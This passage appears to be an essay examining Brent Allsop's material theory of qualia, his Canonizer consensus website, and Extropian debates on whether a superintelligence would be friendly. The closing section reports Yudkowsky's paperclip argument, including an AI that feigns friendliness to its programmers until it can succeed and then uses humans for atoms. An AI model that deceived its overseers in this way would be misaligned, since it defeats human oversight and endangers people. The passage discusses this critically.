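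In 2022 Allsop said that the argument assumes both that neurons do only what logic gates do and that the substitution will succeed. Rafal Smigrodzki, another list member, denied that the argument needs the first assumption. He imagined a brain genetically engineered to use D-glutamate, the mirror image of the usual molecule, with matching receptors. This involves no digital device, but he thought that if such tissue could replace normal tissue without changing the brain's activity or behaviour, that would prove that glutamate has nothing to do with qualia. Papaioannou (2022) added that the replacement could be a black box with anything inside it, provided it interacted with the brain in the same way.

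As for the second assumption, Allsop predicted that the substitution would fail at the first pixel of redness, because the person would report a difference. Resch (2022) replied that a computer can simulate anything that follows known physical laws, so every replacement would fail only if neurons relied on undiscovered physics that no computer can calculate. He offered Allsop a choice between simple qualia with new, uncomputable physics and complex qualia with ordinary physics.

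Resch's choice leaves out a possibility. A computer can calculate a magnet's pull exactly and still not pick up a nail. Similarly, redness might affect the binding system in a way that follows computable laws but that only the right material can produce. Allsop would then need new physics, but that physics could be computable. He would also have to drop the idea that neuroscientists may already have a complete description of whatever has redness, because their description would be missing one of its effects. This version of his theory is bold and testable, but nobody has found such an effect.

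### A replacement that succeeds

On 28 July 2025, in the thread about ChatGPT, Allsop wrote that if redness were a quantum state and binding were entanglement, the substitution would fail, because only the right particle would make the person report redness. But in the same message he wrote that a successful substitution would only "prove that there can be no qualia" in the new system.

The ChatGPT text that Papaioannou posted in reply also addresses this claim, arguing that after a successful substitution the subject would still report seeing red and notice no change. Allsop can claim that the qualia vanished without the subject noticing, but then no replacement, however exact, could count against him. The objection is fair, because a failed substitution would prove him right, and he has already said that a successful one would eliminate the qualia.

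Allsop's 2025 claim about what follows when a replacement works doesn't strictly contradict his 2001 commitment, which was about whether software has the same qualities. But with Moravec's switch, the patient's verdict is the evidence that the qualities are the same. If Allsop won't accept that verdict, he keeps the 2001 commitment only nominally, because he has ruled out the result that would make him act on it.

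The glutamate example has a similar problem. Papaioannou's patient with G3 should refute it by experiencing redness without glutamate, but only if Allsop believed the patient's report.

More charitably, Allsop may have meant that a brain whose neurons only pass signals never had any binding to preserve, since he complained in the same message that Papaioannou defines neurons that way. On 16 August he also said that if another material could have the same redness, this would be a "demonstrable physical fact". He would demonstrate it by binding the two materials into one experience and seeing whether the person said they matched. Papaioannou thought this would work only for compatible materials. He said that beings made of plasma inside stars might have our redness and we could never know.

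Even where the materials are compatible, Allsop's test depends on someone's report. Suppose a natural brain hemisphere is joined to an artificial one and the person says that both have the same redness. Allsop's August message commits him to accepting that report, but his July message gives him a reason not to. He would do better to stand by the 2001 commitment and accept it, because his theory would then be falsifiable.

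### The quale reader

In the 2001 paper, Allsop proposed a "quale reader", an instrument that would detect whatever physical process in a brain has a particular quality. He would begin with one colour at one place in the visual field, since complex emotions and deliberate thoughts are harder to pin down. The instrument's output might be a number or a coloured pixel, neither of which has redness, so its user would have to work out what the output stands for.

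Users would do this by pointing the reader at their own brains. If it indicated redness when they experienced none, or missed redness they did experience, it would be detecting the wrong thing. If its readings always matched their experience, they could then use it to examine other people. Allsop admitted that its readings of other people would be less certain than our knowledge of our own experience.

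Calibration of this kind would be useful, but it can't settle whether Allsop or the functionalists are right. In an ordinary brain, the material and the job it does always occur together, so a reader that is never wrong could be tracking either one. In a patient with replaced tissue, a different material would do the same job. A reader tuned to glutamate would then detect no redness while the patient reported seeing it, and someone would have to decide whether to believe the reader or the patient.

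### Three ways of "effing"

People call the taste of salt ineffable because no description conveys it. Allsop uses "effing" to mean conveying it anyway, and distinguished three forms of it in the 2023 paper.

The weak form relies on a dictionary that Allsop hopes science will supply, identifying which physical process is redness and which is greenness. With it, researchers could examine two people's brains and find, for example, that one person's redness is like the other's greenness. This assumes that the same material behaving in the same way has the same quality in everyone.

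In the stronger form, a person gains a quality they have never experienced, which Allsop calls "grue" in his example. Engineers would add the right material to the person's brain, bind it to the rest of their experience and throw a switch, and the person would learn what grue is like. The 2001 paper has a more ordinary case, a person born unable to taste salt. Doctors alter the relevant part of the brain and stimulate it without salt, and the patient says, "Oh THAT'S what salt tastes like". The idea isn't far-fetched, because surgeons could already make patients see a spot of light in a dark room by stimulating the visual cortex.

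The strongest form joins two brains. Allsop was discussing it by November 1999, when Glen Finney, another Extropian, wondered what would happen if he could connect someone else's V4, an area involved in colour vision, to everything his own V4 feeds. Allsop (1999), in *qualia*, was sure that something like this would be possible and looked forward to introducing his dog to colour. By 2023 he was describing a "neural ponytail", an idea borrowed from the film *Avatar*, that would link two brains as the corpus callosum links the two halves of one brain. Two people linked this way would feel both sides of a hug. If one person's colours were inverted relative to the other's, each would see the scene in front of them in their own colours and the scene behind them, through the other's eyes, in the other person's colours.

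Success would be astonishing, but functionalists could accept it. They would say that the ponytail had made two brains process information as one.

### Resch's doubts about joined brains

Resch doubted that the ponytail would do what Allsop wants. In July 2025 he pointed out that a colour-blind person's visual cortex may lack the circuitry for colours they have never seen. He cited experiments in which monkeys with genetically altered retinas took several weeks to tell new colours apart. He also asked what would happen if someone who loves chocolate were joined to someone who hates it. The merged mind might love it, hate it or have some third reaction, but at least one of the original people would not learn what chocolate was like for the other.

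Allsop replied that chocolate is a needlessly complicated example. He said that if one person disliked redness because of bad experiences and another liked it because of good ones, a joined mind could be aware of both rednesses, each bound to its own memories. For people without the right circuitry, he pointed to the stronger form of effing, which would add it.

Resch objected that if surgeons rewire a colour-blind person's cortex to process colour as other people's does, that person is no longer colour-blind, so no colour-blind person has learned anything. To let a beetle feel what Allsop feels when he listens to Bach, he said, they would have to turn its brain into something like a human one. He also thought that merged minds couldn't trust their memories of life before the merger, because a brain re-creates a memory each time it recalls it, and the merged brain would do this with different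 circuitry.

The first of these points seems too strong. When a blind person's sight is restored, we don't usually deny that they have learned what seeing is like just because they are no longer blind. The point about memory is better, but it would apply to any change in the brain, including recovery from an injury. Allsop could also avoid relying on memory by having the joined mind compare two patches of colour it experiences at the same moment.

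But the comparison helps only if joining the brains leaves the patches as they were, and Resch gave a reason to doubt that. He denies that redness is a basic element. Every red he has experienced had a place in a visual field, and he suspects that all the colours might change if the field gained or lost a dimension of colour. Allsop needs redness to be able to move from one brain to another unchanged, like an atom moving between molecules, which is assumed in the ponytail example.

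### Decoding colour from other people's brains

Researchers can compare brains even though they can't join them yet. Allsop has complained that experimenters use a separate map for each person, and in 2023 he asked them to look for physical patterns that recur across brains, including those of colour-blind people.

His description of common practice was accurate. *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Irani, 2024) notes that researchers have typically trained "brain encoders", programs that predict a brain's response to an image, separately for each person. The paper introduces an encoder that trains on many people at once, but it still learns a separate description of every voxel, the small block of tissue that a scanner measures as a unit. Those descriptions could therefore hide individual differences, much as Allsop feared.

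A study by two neuroscientists in Tübingen comes closer to what he asked for. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, scanned 15 adults with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Participants watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across their field of view, and the researchers used these scans to match patterns of activity in one brain to those in another. Participants then watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness. The researchers tested whether a program trained on the colour scans of some participants could identify which colour a different participant was seeing.

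It did so significantly better than chance. Researchers could previously decode colour this way only within the same brain, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025).

The alignment used no colour, so it couldn't correct for the kind of inversion Allsop has in mind. If one participant's visual cortex had responded to red as everyone else's responds to green, the program would have tended to label that person's red rings green. The result is therefore evidence that large differences of this kind aren't common, at least in the areas and patterns that the scanner picks up. It doesn't rule out an occasional unusual brain, since the sample was small and the program could beat chance while still making many errors. The researchers also didn't test blue, which the visual system handles differently.

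The study is much weaker evidence about what redness is. Some of the areas that process the centre of gaze responded more strongly to yellow, while areas that process the edges responded more strongly to red or green. The program partly relied on this shared layout, which shows where in the cortex the response to a colour is strongest but not what the response is made of. Functional MRI can't distinguish glutamate from glycine. Several of the areas involved, such as V1 and V2, also come early in visual processing, whereas Allsop puts redness at the end.

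Bannert told Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, that people's experiences of colour might differ drastically even if their brains respond alike, because the mapping from brain activity to experience could vary from person to person. Allsop's theory doesn't allow the mapping to vary, so if two brains matched in the right physical detail, he would conclude that their owners saw the same redness. The weak form of effing depends on this assumption, which the Tübingen experiment can't test.

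## How Canonizer counts agreement on consciousness and friendly AI

Allsop has tried to record how many people believe each theory of redness, though no experiment has yet shown which one is right. In the 2001 paper, he conceded that very few people believed anything like his theory, and that someone could take this as evidence against it. By 2023 he was reporting that most participants on Canonizer, the website he launched in 2006, supported the theory.

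### Camps and parent camps

In *Canonizer 2.0*, a December message to extropy-chat, Allsop (2018) explained the site by comparing it with Wikipedia. He thinks Wikipedia works well until its contributors disagree and start undoing each other's edits. He would like them to move the disputed part to Canonizer, where each side can state its own view.

The first person at a topic writes a statement of their position, which becomes a camp. Someone who objects can negotiate over the wording or open a competing camp. The two sides then look for what they still agree on, such as the belief that science can study consciousness, and put it in a shared parent camp. People sign the camp they support, and their support also counts towards its parent.

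Suppose 20 people join a topic on consciousness:

| Camp | People who sign it directly | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parent: experiences have qualities that science can study | 2 | 14 |
| Sub-camp: only the right material has these qualities | 5 | 5 |
| Sub-camp: any material has them if it is organised the right way | 7 | 7 |
| Rival: science will never explain experience | 6 | 6 |

The parent camp has 70% support, but only a quarter of the participants have said the material matters, and more have said it doesn't.

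Readers can give some participants more weight than others. In a 2012 talk summarised by the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Allsop proposed that people choose experts they trust and then see what those experts collectively think about an issue. In the example, a reader who trusts five of the participants, four of them from the "right material" camp, would find 80% support for the view with the lowest total in the table. This could help someone who already knows whom to trust, but it also means that any "expert consensus" on the site depends on who picked the experts.

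Allsop expects Canonizer's design to encourage consensus. If a camp splits, each half has fewer supporters and less influence, so everyone has a reason to find wording they can all support. Unfortunately, this also gives them a reason to make the wording vague.

He also wants each camp to say what evidence would make its members switch camps. Experimenters could then test for that evidence until only one camp was left, and the subject could go back to Wikipedia. He told the list that data from the Large Hadron Collider had already refuted one camp on the site, though he didn't say which. He also suggests judging a new argument by how many people it converts, though that measures how persuasive the argument is rather than how good it is.

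### The consciousness numbers

The consciousness topic has been the site's main example. Allsop wrote in *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"* (2012) that "Property Dualism" was the leading camp in July 2012. Property dualists think that experiences have properties beyond those physicists describe. A newer camp sympathetic to Dennett, "Representational Functionalism", was growing quickly but was still behind.

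In a later message on the PhilPapers philosophy forum, Allsop named the two leading general camps as "Functional Property Dualism" and "Material Property Dualism". Functional Property Dualism, judging by its name, ties experience to what a system does, which would imply that suitable software could have experiences. Chalmers holds a view of this kind. Material Property Dualism sounds like Allsop's own view.

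By early 2023, Allsop counted 69 participants, of whom "more than 43 (63%)" supported the Representational Qualia Theory camp. Neither 43 nor 44 out of 69 rounds to 63%, so the supporter count was probably not a whole number, which could happen if the site divides one person's support among several camps.

Functionalists are among these supporters. Allsop wrote in the forum message that all the Representational Functionalists agreed with the important doctrines of the Representational Qualia Theory camp, and his 2023 paper still lists a functionalist theory under that camp. Functionalists reject his conclusion that software can't feel anything, so the 63% doesn't measure support for that conclusion. His paper doesn't divide the total among the sub-camps. If the functionalist camps were still as popular as they were in the forum message, most of the 43 supporters could disagree with him about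 computers.

Even their agreement may be partly verbal. According to the 2023 paper, supporters of the parent camp all accept Allsop's definition of consciousness, with its "elemental intrinsic qualities". But in the forum message, Allsop explained that functionalists define "quale" in a "light" way, while dualists define it in a "classic" or "ineffable" way. If the word means different things to the two groups, they can accept the same definition of consciousness and still disagree about what it means. Allsop and Resch disagreed most about whether redness is an intrinsic quality of some material or something a system does. Supporters of the parent camp can answer either way, so the camp has not reached a consensus on that question.

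Allsop compares the camps to a "dynamic petition" that he hopes will eventually persuade neuroscientists to look for redness in the brain. The comparison is a good one, since a functionalist and a dualist can both ask for the same experiment. He also makes the stronger claim that the count is evidence of more consensus than anyone realises.

### How Dennett came to be on the list

Dennett is the most surprising name listed under the parent camp, because he was the best-known critic of qualia and Allsop had spent years arguing against him.

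The listing goes back to an open letter from Allsop to Dennett and another philosopher, Keith Frankish, on 14 July 2012. The property dualists were drafting a new camp statement attacking Dennett for saying that we only seem to have qualia. The functionalists had proposed a kinder reading, on which Dennett accepts that people have experiences and denies only that these have magical properties beyond "the causal structure and dynamics of physics". Allsop asked Dennett in the letter what he really thought.

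According to the forum message, Dennett replied, which led to a new functionalist sub-camp named "Dennett's Predictive Bayesian Coding Theory". Allsop described this as a significant update to Dennett's older "Multiple Drafts" theory and counted Dennett among the functionalists who unanimously accepted the parent camp's main doctrines. But he also reported that Dennett thought it best to ignore or "quine" qualia, and that Dennett hadn't yet addressed the issue raised in the letter.

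Dennett's 1988 essay "Quining Qualia" argued that nothing has the special properties philosophers give to qualia, including being intrinsic. If he had accepted a definition of consciousness as "elemental intrinsic qualities", he would have given up one of his most famous positions.

Allsop's evidence that Dennett accepted anything like Representational Qualia Theory is weak. The 2023 paper says that "supporters" of the Dennett camp placed it under that theory, and cites a personal communication from Dennett without quoting it. Dennett may have agreed to a mild version of the parent statement, perhaps that people have experiences and that science can study them. He may also have sent a polite reply that Allsop read too hopefully. Dennett died in 2024, so no one can ask him. Without his own words, the listing shows where Allsop and the camp's supporters think his theory belongs, and shouldn't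 count as his endorsement.

### Wallace's objections and the PhilPapers surveys

Allsop relaunched the site as Canonizer 2.0 on 21 December 2018, paying for it partly with what he called "a little Ether money" (Ether is a cryptocurrency). He announced it on extropy-chat with a video by his partner Jim Bennett, and invited members to donate until the company could sell its own security tokens.

William Flynn Wallace, a social psychologist on the list, couldn't tell what Canonizer was for. If it was a survey, he wanted to know who the respondents were and what qualified them. He also asked who had written the questions, because a small change in wording can change the answers greatly. Later he asked whether Allsop would check other people's data for rigour, and who would check Allsop's.

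Allsop answered that people use traditional surveys to find what others disagree about, while he wanted to use Canonizer to find what they agree about and build on it. He said the crowd would do the checking, as on Wikipedia. Wallace (2018) found this much clearer and concluded that Allsop was setting up a forum that neither produced data nor vetted it. He called it a very good idea and said he would probably get involved, though he wouldn't vouch for its market value.

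Wallace's description of what the site can do seems right to me, but it leaves little reason to care about the percentages. If Canonizer isn't sampling opinion, the 63% figure applies only to those 69 participants. Allsop hasn't consistently accepted this. In 2012 he called the consciousness topic a "survey" and wrote of a "leading expert consensus", and in 2023 he offered the figures as evidence about the field. He can reasonably say that Canonizer is for building agreement, but then he can't also use it to measure how much agreement there already was.

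Allsop told Wallace that Chalmers had raised the same concerns when he heard about Canonizer, and had then taken the idea and done it "the traditional way". Allsop is the only source for this story. He was referring to the PhilPapers surveys, in which Chalmers and the philosopher David Bourget asked academic philosophers multiple-choice questions. Allsop considered the result a "disaster" that falsely reinforced the belief that nobody agrees about consciousness.

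He was writing after the first survey, in 2009. About 1,800 philosophers took part in the second, in 2020. Functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, with 33% accepting or leaning towards it, followed by dualism with 22%. Another 13% chose the identity theory, which says that experiences are physical states of the brain and is arguably the closest of the three to Allsop's view. About 3% thought that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 39% thought that some future ones would be. The 39% figure doesn't count against Allsop, who also expects conscious machines if engineers use the right materials.

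Allsop has a point that a question that makes philosophers choose between functionalism and dualism will divide them, even if nearly all of them would sign a statement that the redness of a strawberry depends on the brain. But an ordinary survey can also find agreement if it includes a question about a shared claim. In the same 2020 survey, 62% said there is a hard problem of consciousness. Allsop says that claim is mistaken, and he reports almost exactly the same level of support for his own camp.

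The two projects also differ in whom they count. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed everyone on a list of philosophers, so we know who didn't answer. Canonizer counts people who choose to take part, and Allsop has invited them from places where he has been explaining his theory for years. People who think the approach is confused have little reason to join a camp.

### Whether a superintelligence would be friendly

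Allsop has also used Canonizer for an argument about Friendly AI, or AI designed to be benevolent. In May 2007, in an extropy-chat thread called *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, he asked people in the different camps to condense their old posts into short statements, on the list or the site. Newcomers could then learn what each side thought without reading years of messages.

His own reasons for optimism appear in a much older discussion on the Extropians list. A member calling himself Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to us, since in its place he would probably find humans too dull to bother with. In *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Allsop (2000) asked him to imagine that a pack of dogs had created us. He argued that we would see how much dogs enjoy smells and want to know what that was like. The dogs could help us find out, and we would gladly give them colour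 vision in return.

He also did not think that a growing civilisation would forget its creators. People spend only a tiny fraction of their time on ants, but they study them and try to save rare species. If our powers increase enough, a smaller share of our effort can still provide more help. He pointed out that 0.1% of a billion is far more than 1% of ten. He added that a future with some sentient species missing could never be as good as one that included everybody.

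Allsop didn't expect people to stay as helpless as ants. Michael Lorrey, another Extropian, thought that a superintelligence would improve itself exponentially while most of civilisation was still moving at a biological pace. Allsop asked whether some god would forbid people to upgrade themselves, and said he planned to alter himself however necessary to keep up. This doesn't answer Lorrey's worry about speed, because people might be free to upgrade and still not manage it in time.

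The argument about ants also has a gap. A small share of an enormous effort is a lot of help, but only if the share isn't zero, and the original question was whether an AI would devote any effort to us. People publish papers about ants, but they also destroy ants' nests whenever they want to build something.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, was in the same discussion. He told Zero Powers that boredom with lesser minds is how an evolved human would feel, and is no guide to how an AI would feel. Yudkowsky (2000) was answering a pessimist, but his reply applies equally to Allsop's dog analogy. We like dogs and are curious about them because of how we evolved. An AI with a different history might have no such feelings, and it could be dangerous without disliking us. When someone asked why an AI would bother to exterminate billions of people,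 Yudkowsky said it would have no motive to. His worry was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and would use us for spare parts.

This rests on the idea that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Yudkowsky distinguished "supergoals", the ends an AI is built to pursue, from "subgoals", the steps it chooses to reach them. Once an AI is intelligent enough, its makers can still set its supergoals but can no longer dictate its subgoals. An AI with the supergoal of sharing experiences with other creatures might behave as Allsop hopes, but a more intelligent AI with a different supergoal would just be better at achieving that one. Yudkowsky was still making this case in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan published by Econlib (2016), using the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine wouldn't hate people, but it could use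 the atoms they are made of, and it would have reason to convince its programmers that it was friendly until it was nearly certain of success. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the other formulations too full of jargon to judge.

Allsop's answer would have to come from his view of freedom. He defined free will as the ability to find out what is best and then pursue it. In an exchange that Allsop quoted, a list member called Hal, presumably the programmer Hal Finney, objected by asking why seeking "the best" was freedom if maximising an owner's return on investment was slavery, and what the best was supposed to be best at. In another message the same day, Allsop said that no one can be enslaved by reliably getting what is truly best. He argued that desires someone else has wired into us make us unfree, and gave the example of evolution and sex. He said that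 we will be free when we can rewire ourselves to want what we want to want, and he looked forward to making paperwork more enjoyable than sex.

A mind that can rewire its pleasures still needs some reason to choose one set over another. Finney had similarly argued, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted, that a system that "chooses its own goals" seems contradictory because choosing presupposes a ranking. And if an AI could learn to love paperwork, it could learn to love making paperclips. Allsop's argument therefore requires a fact about what is best, which any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and then care about. In 2000 Yudkowsky didn't rule this out. He thought that if an objective morality existed, a superintelligence would throw away the goals its programmers had suggested. On that assumption he and Allsop held similar views, but Allsop was much more willing to rely on it.

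Allsop's theory of consciousness makes it harder for him to argue that a superintelligence would be kind to us. In his story about the dogs, we are kind to them because smells and colours are wonderful to experience. But Allsop thinks ordinary software can't experience anything, and in the same message he said that throwing a computer away was fine because it can't feel. A superintelligence running on such a computer wouldn't enjoy the dogs' smells. It might still be curious about them, as he predicted in 2001, but only if curiosity were among its goals. So his best reason for expecting kindness applies only to machines made from the right materials, and he believes nobody is building those yet.

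Someone can also dismiss the fear of unfriendly AI without thinking that AI will be moral. Answering Allsop's request, Russell Wallace (2007) argued in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea* that people who ask whether AI will be friendly are picturing a metal man with a human mind, and that they might as well ask whether it will have a beard. He expected AI's abilities to be uneven, like those of an F-22 fighter, which flies much faster than a bird but can't feed, repair or reproduce itself, and which no practical engineer would try to make do so. He also thought that intelligence exists only in relation to some job, and that people supply the jobs, so AI would remain an extension of the human mind.

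Russell Wallace's point about metal men also counts against Allsop's example of dogs, but it doesn't remove Yudkowsky's worry, since a machine can do damage while doing a job people gave it. Allsop and Wallace could both join a camp saying that fear of unfriendly AI is a mistake, but for different reasons. Allsop expects a superintelligence with a will of its own to choose what is good, while Wallace doesn't expect AI to have a will of its own.
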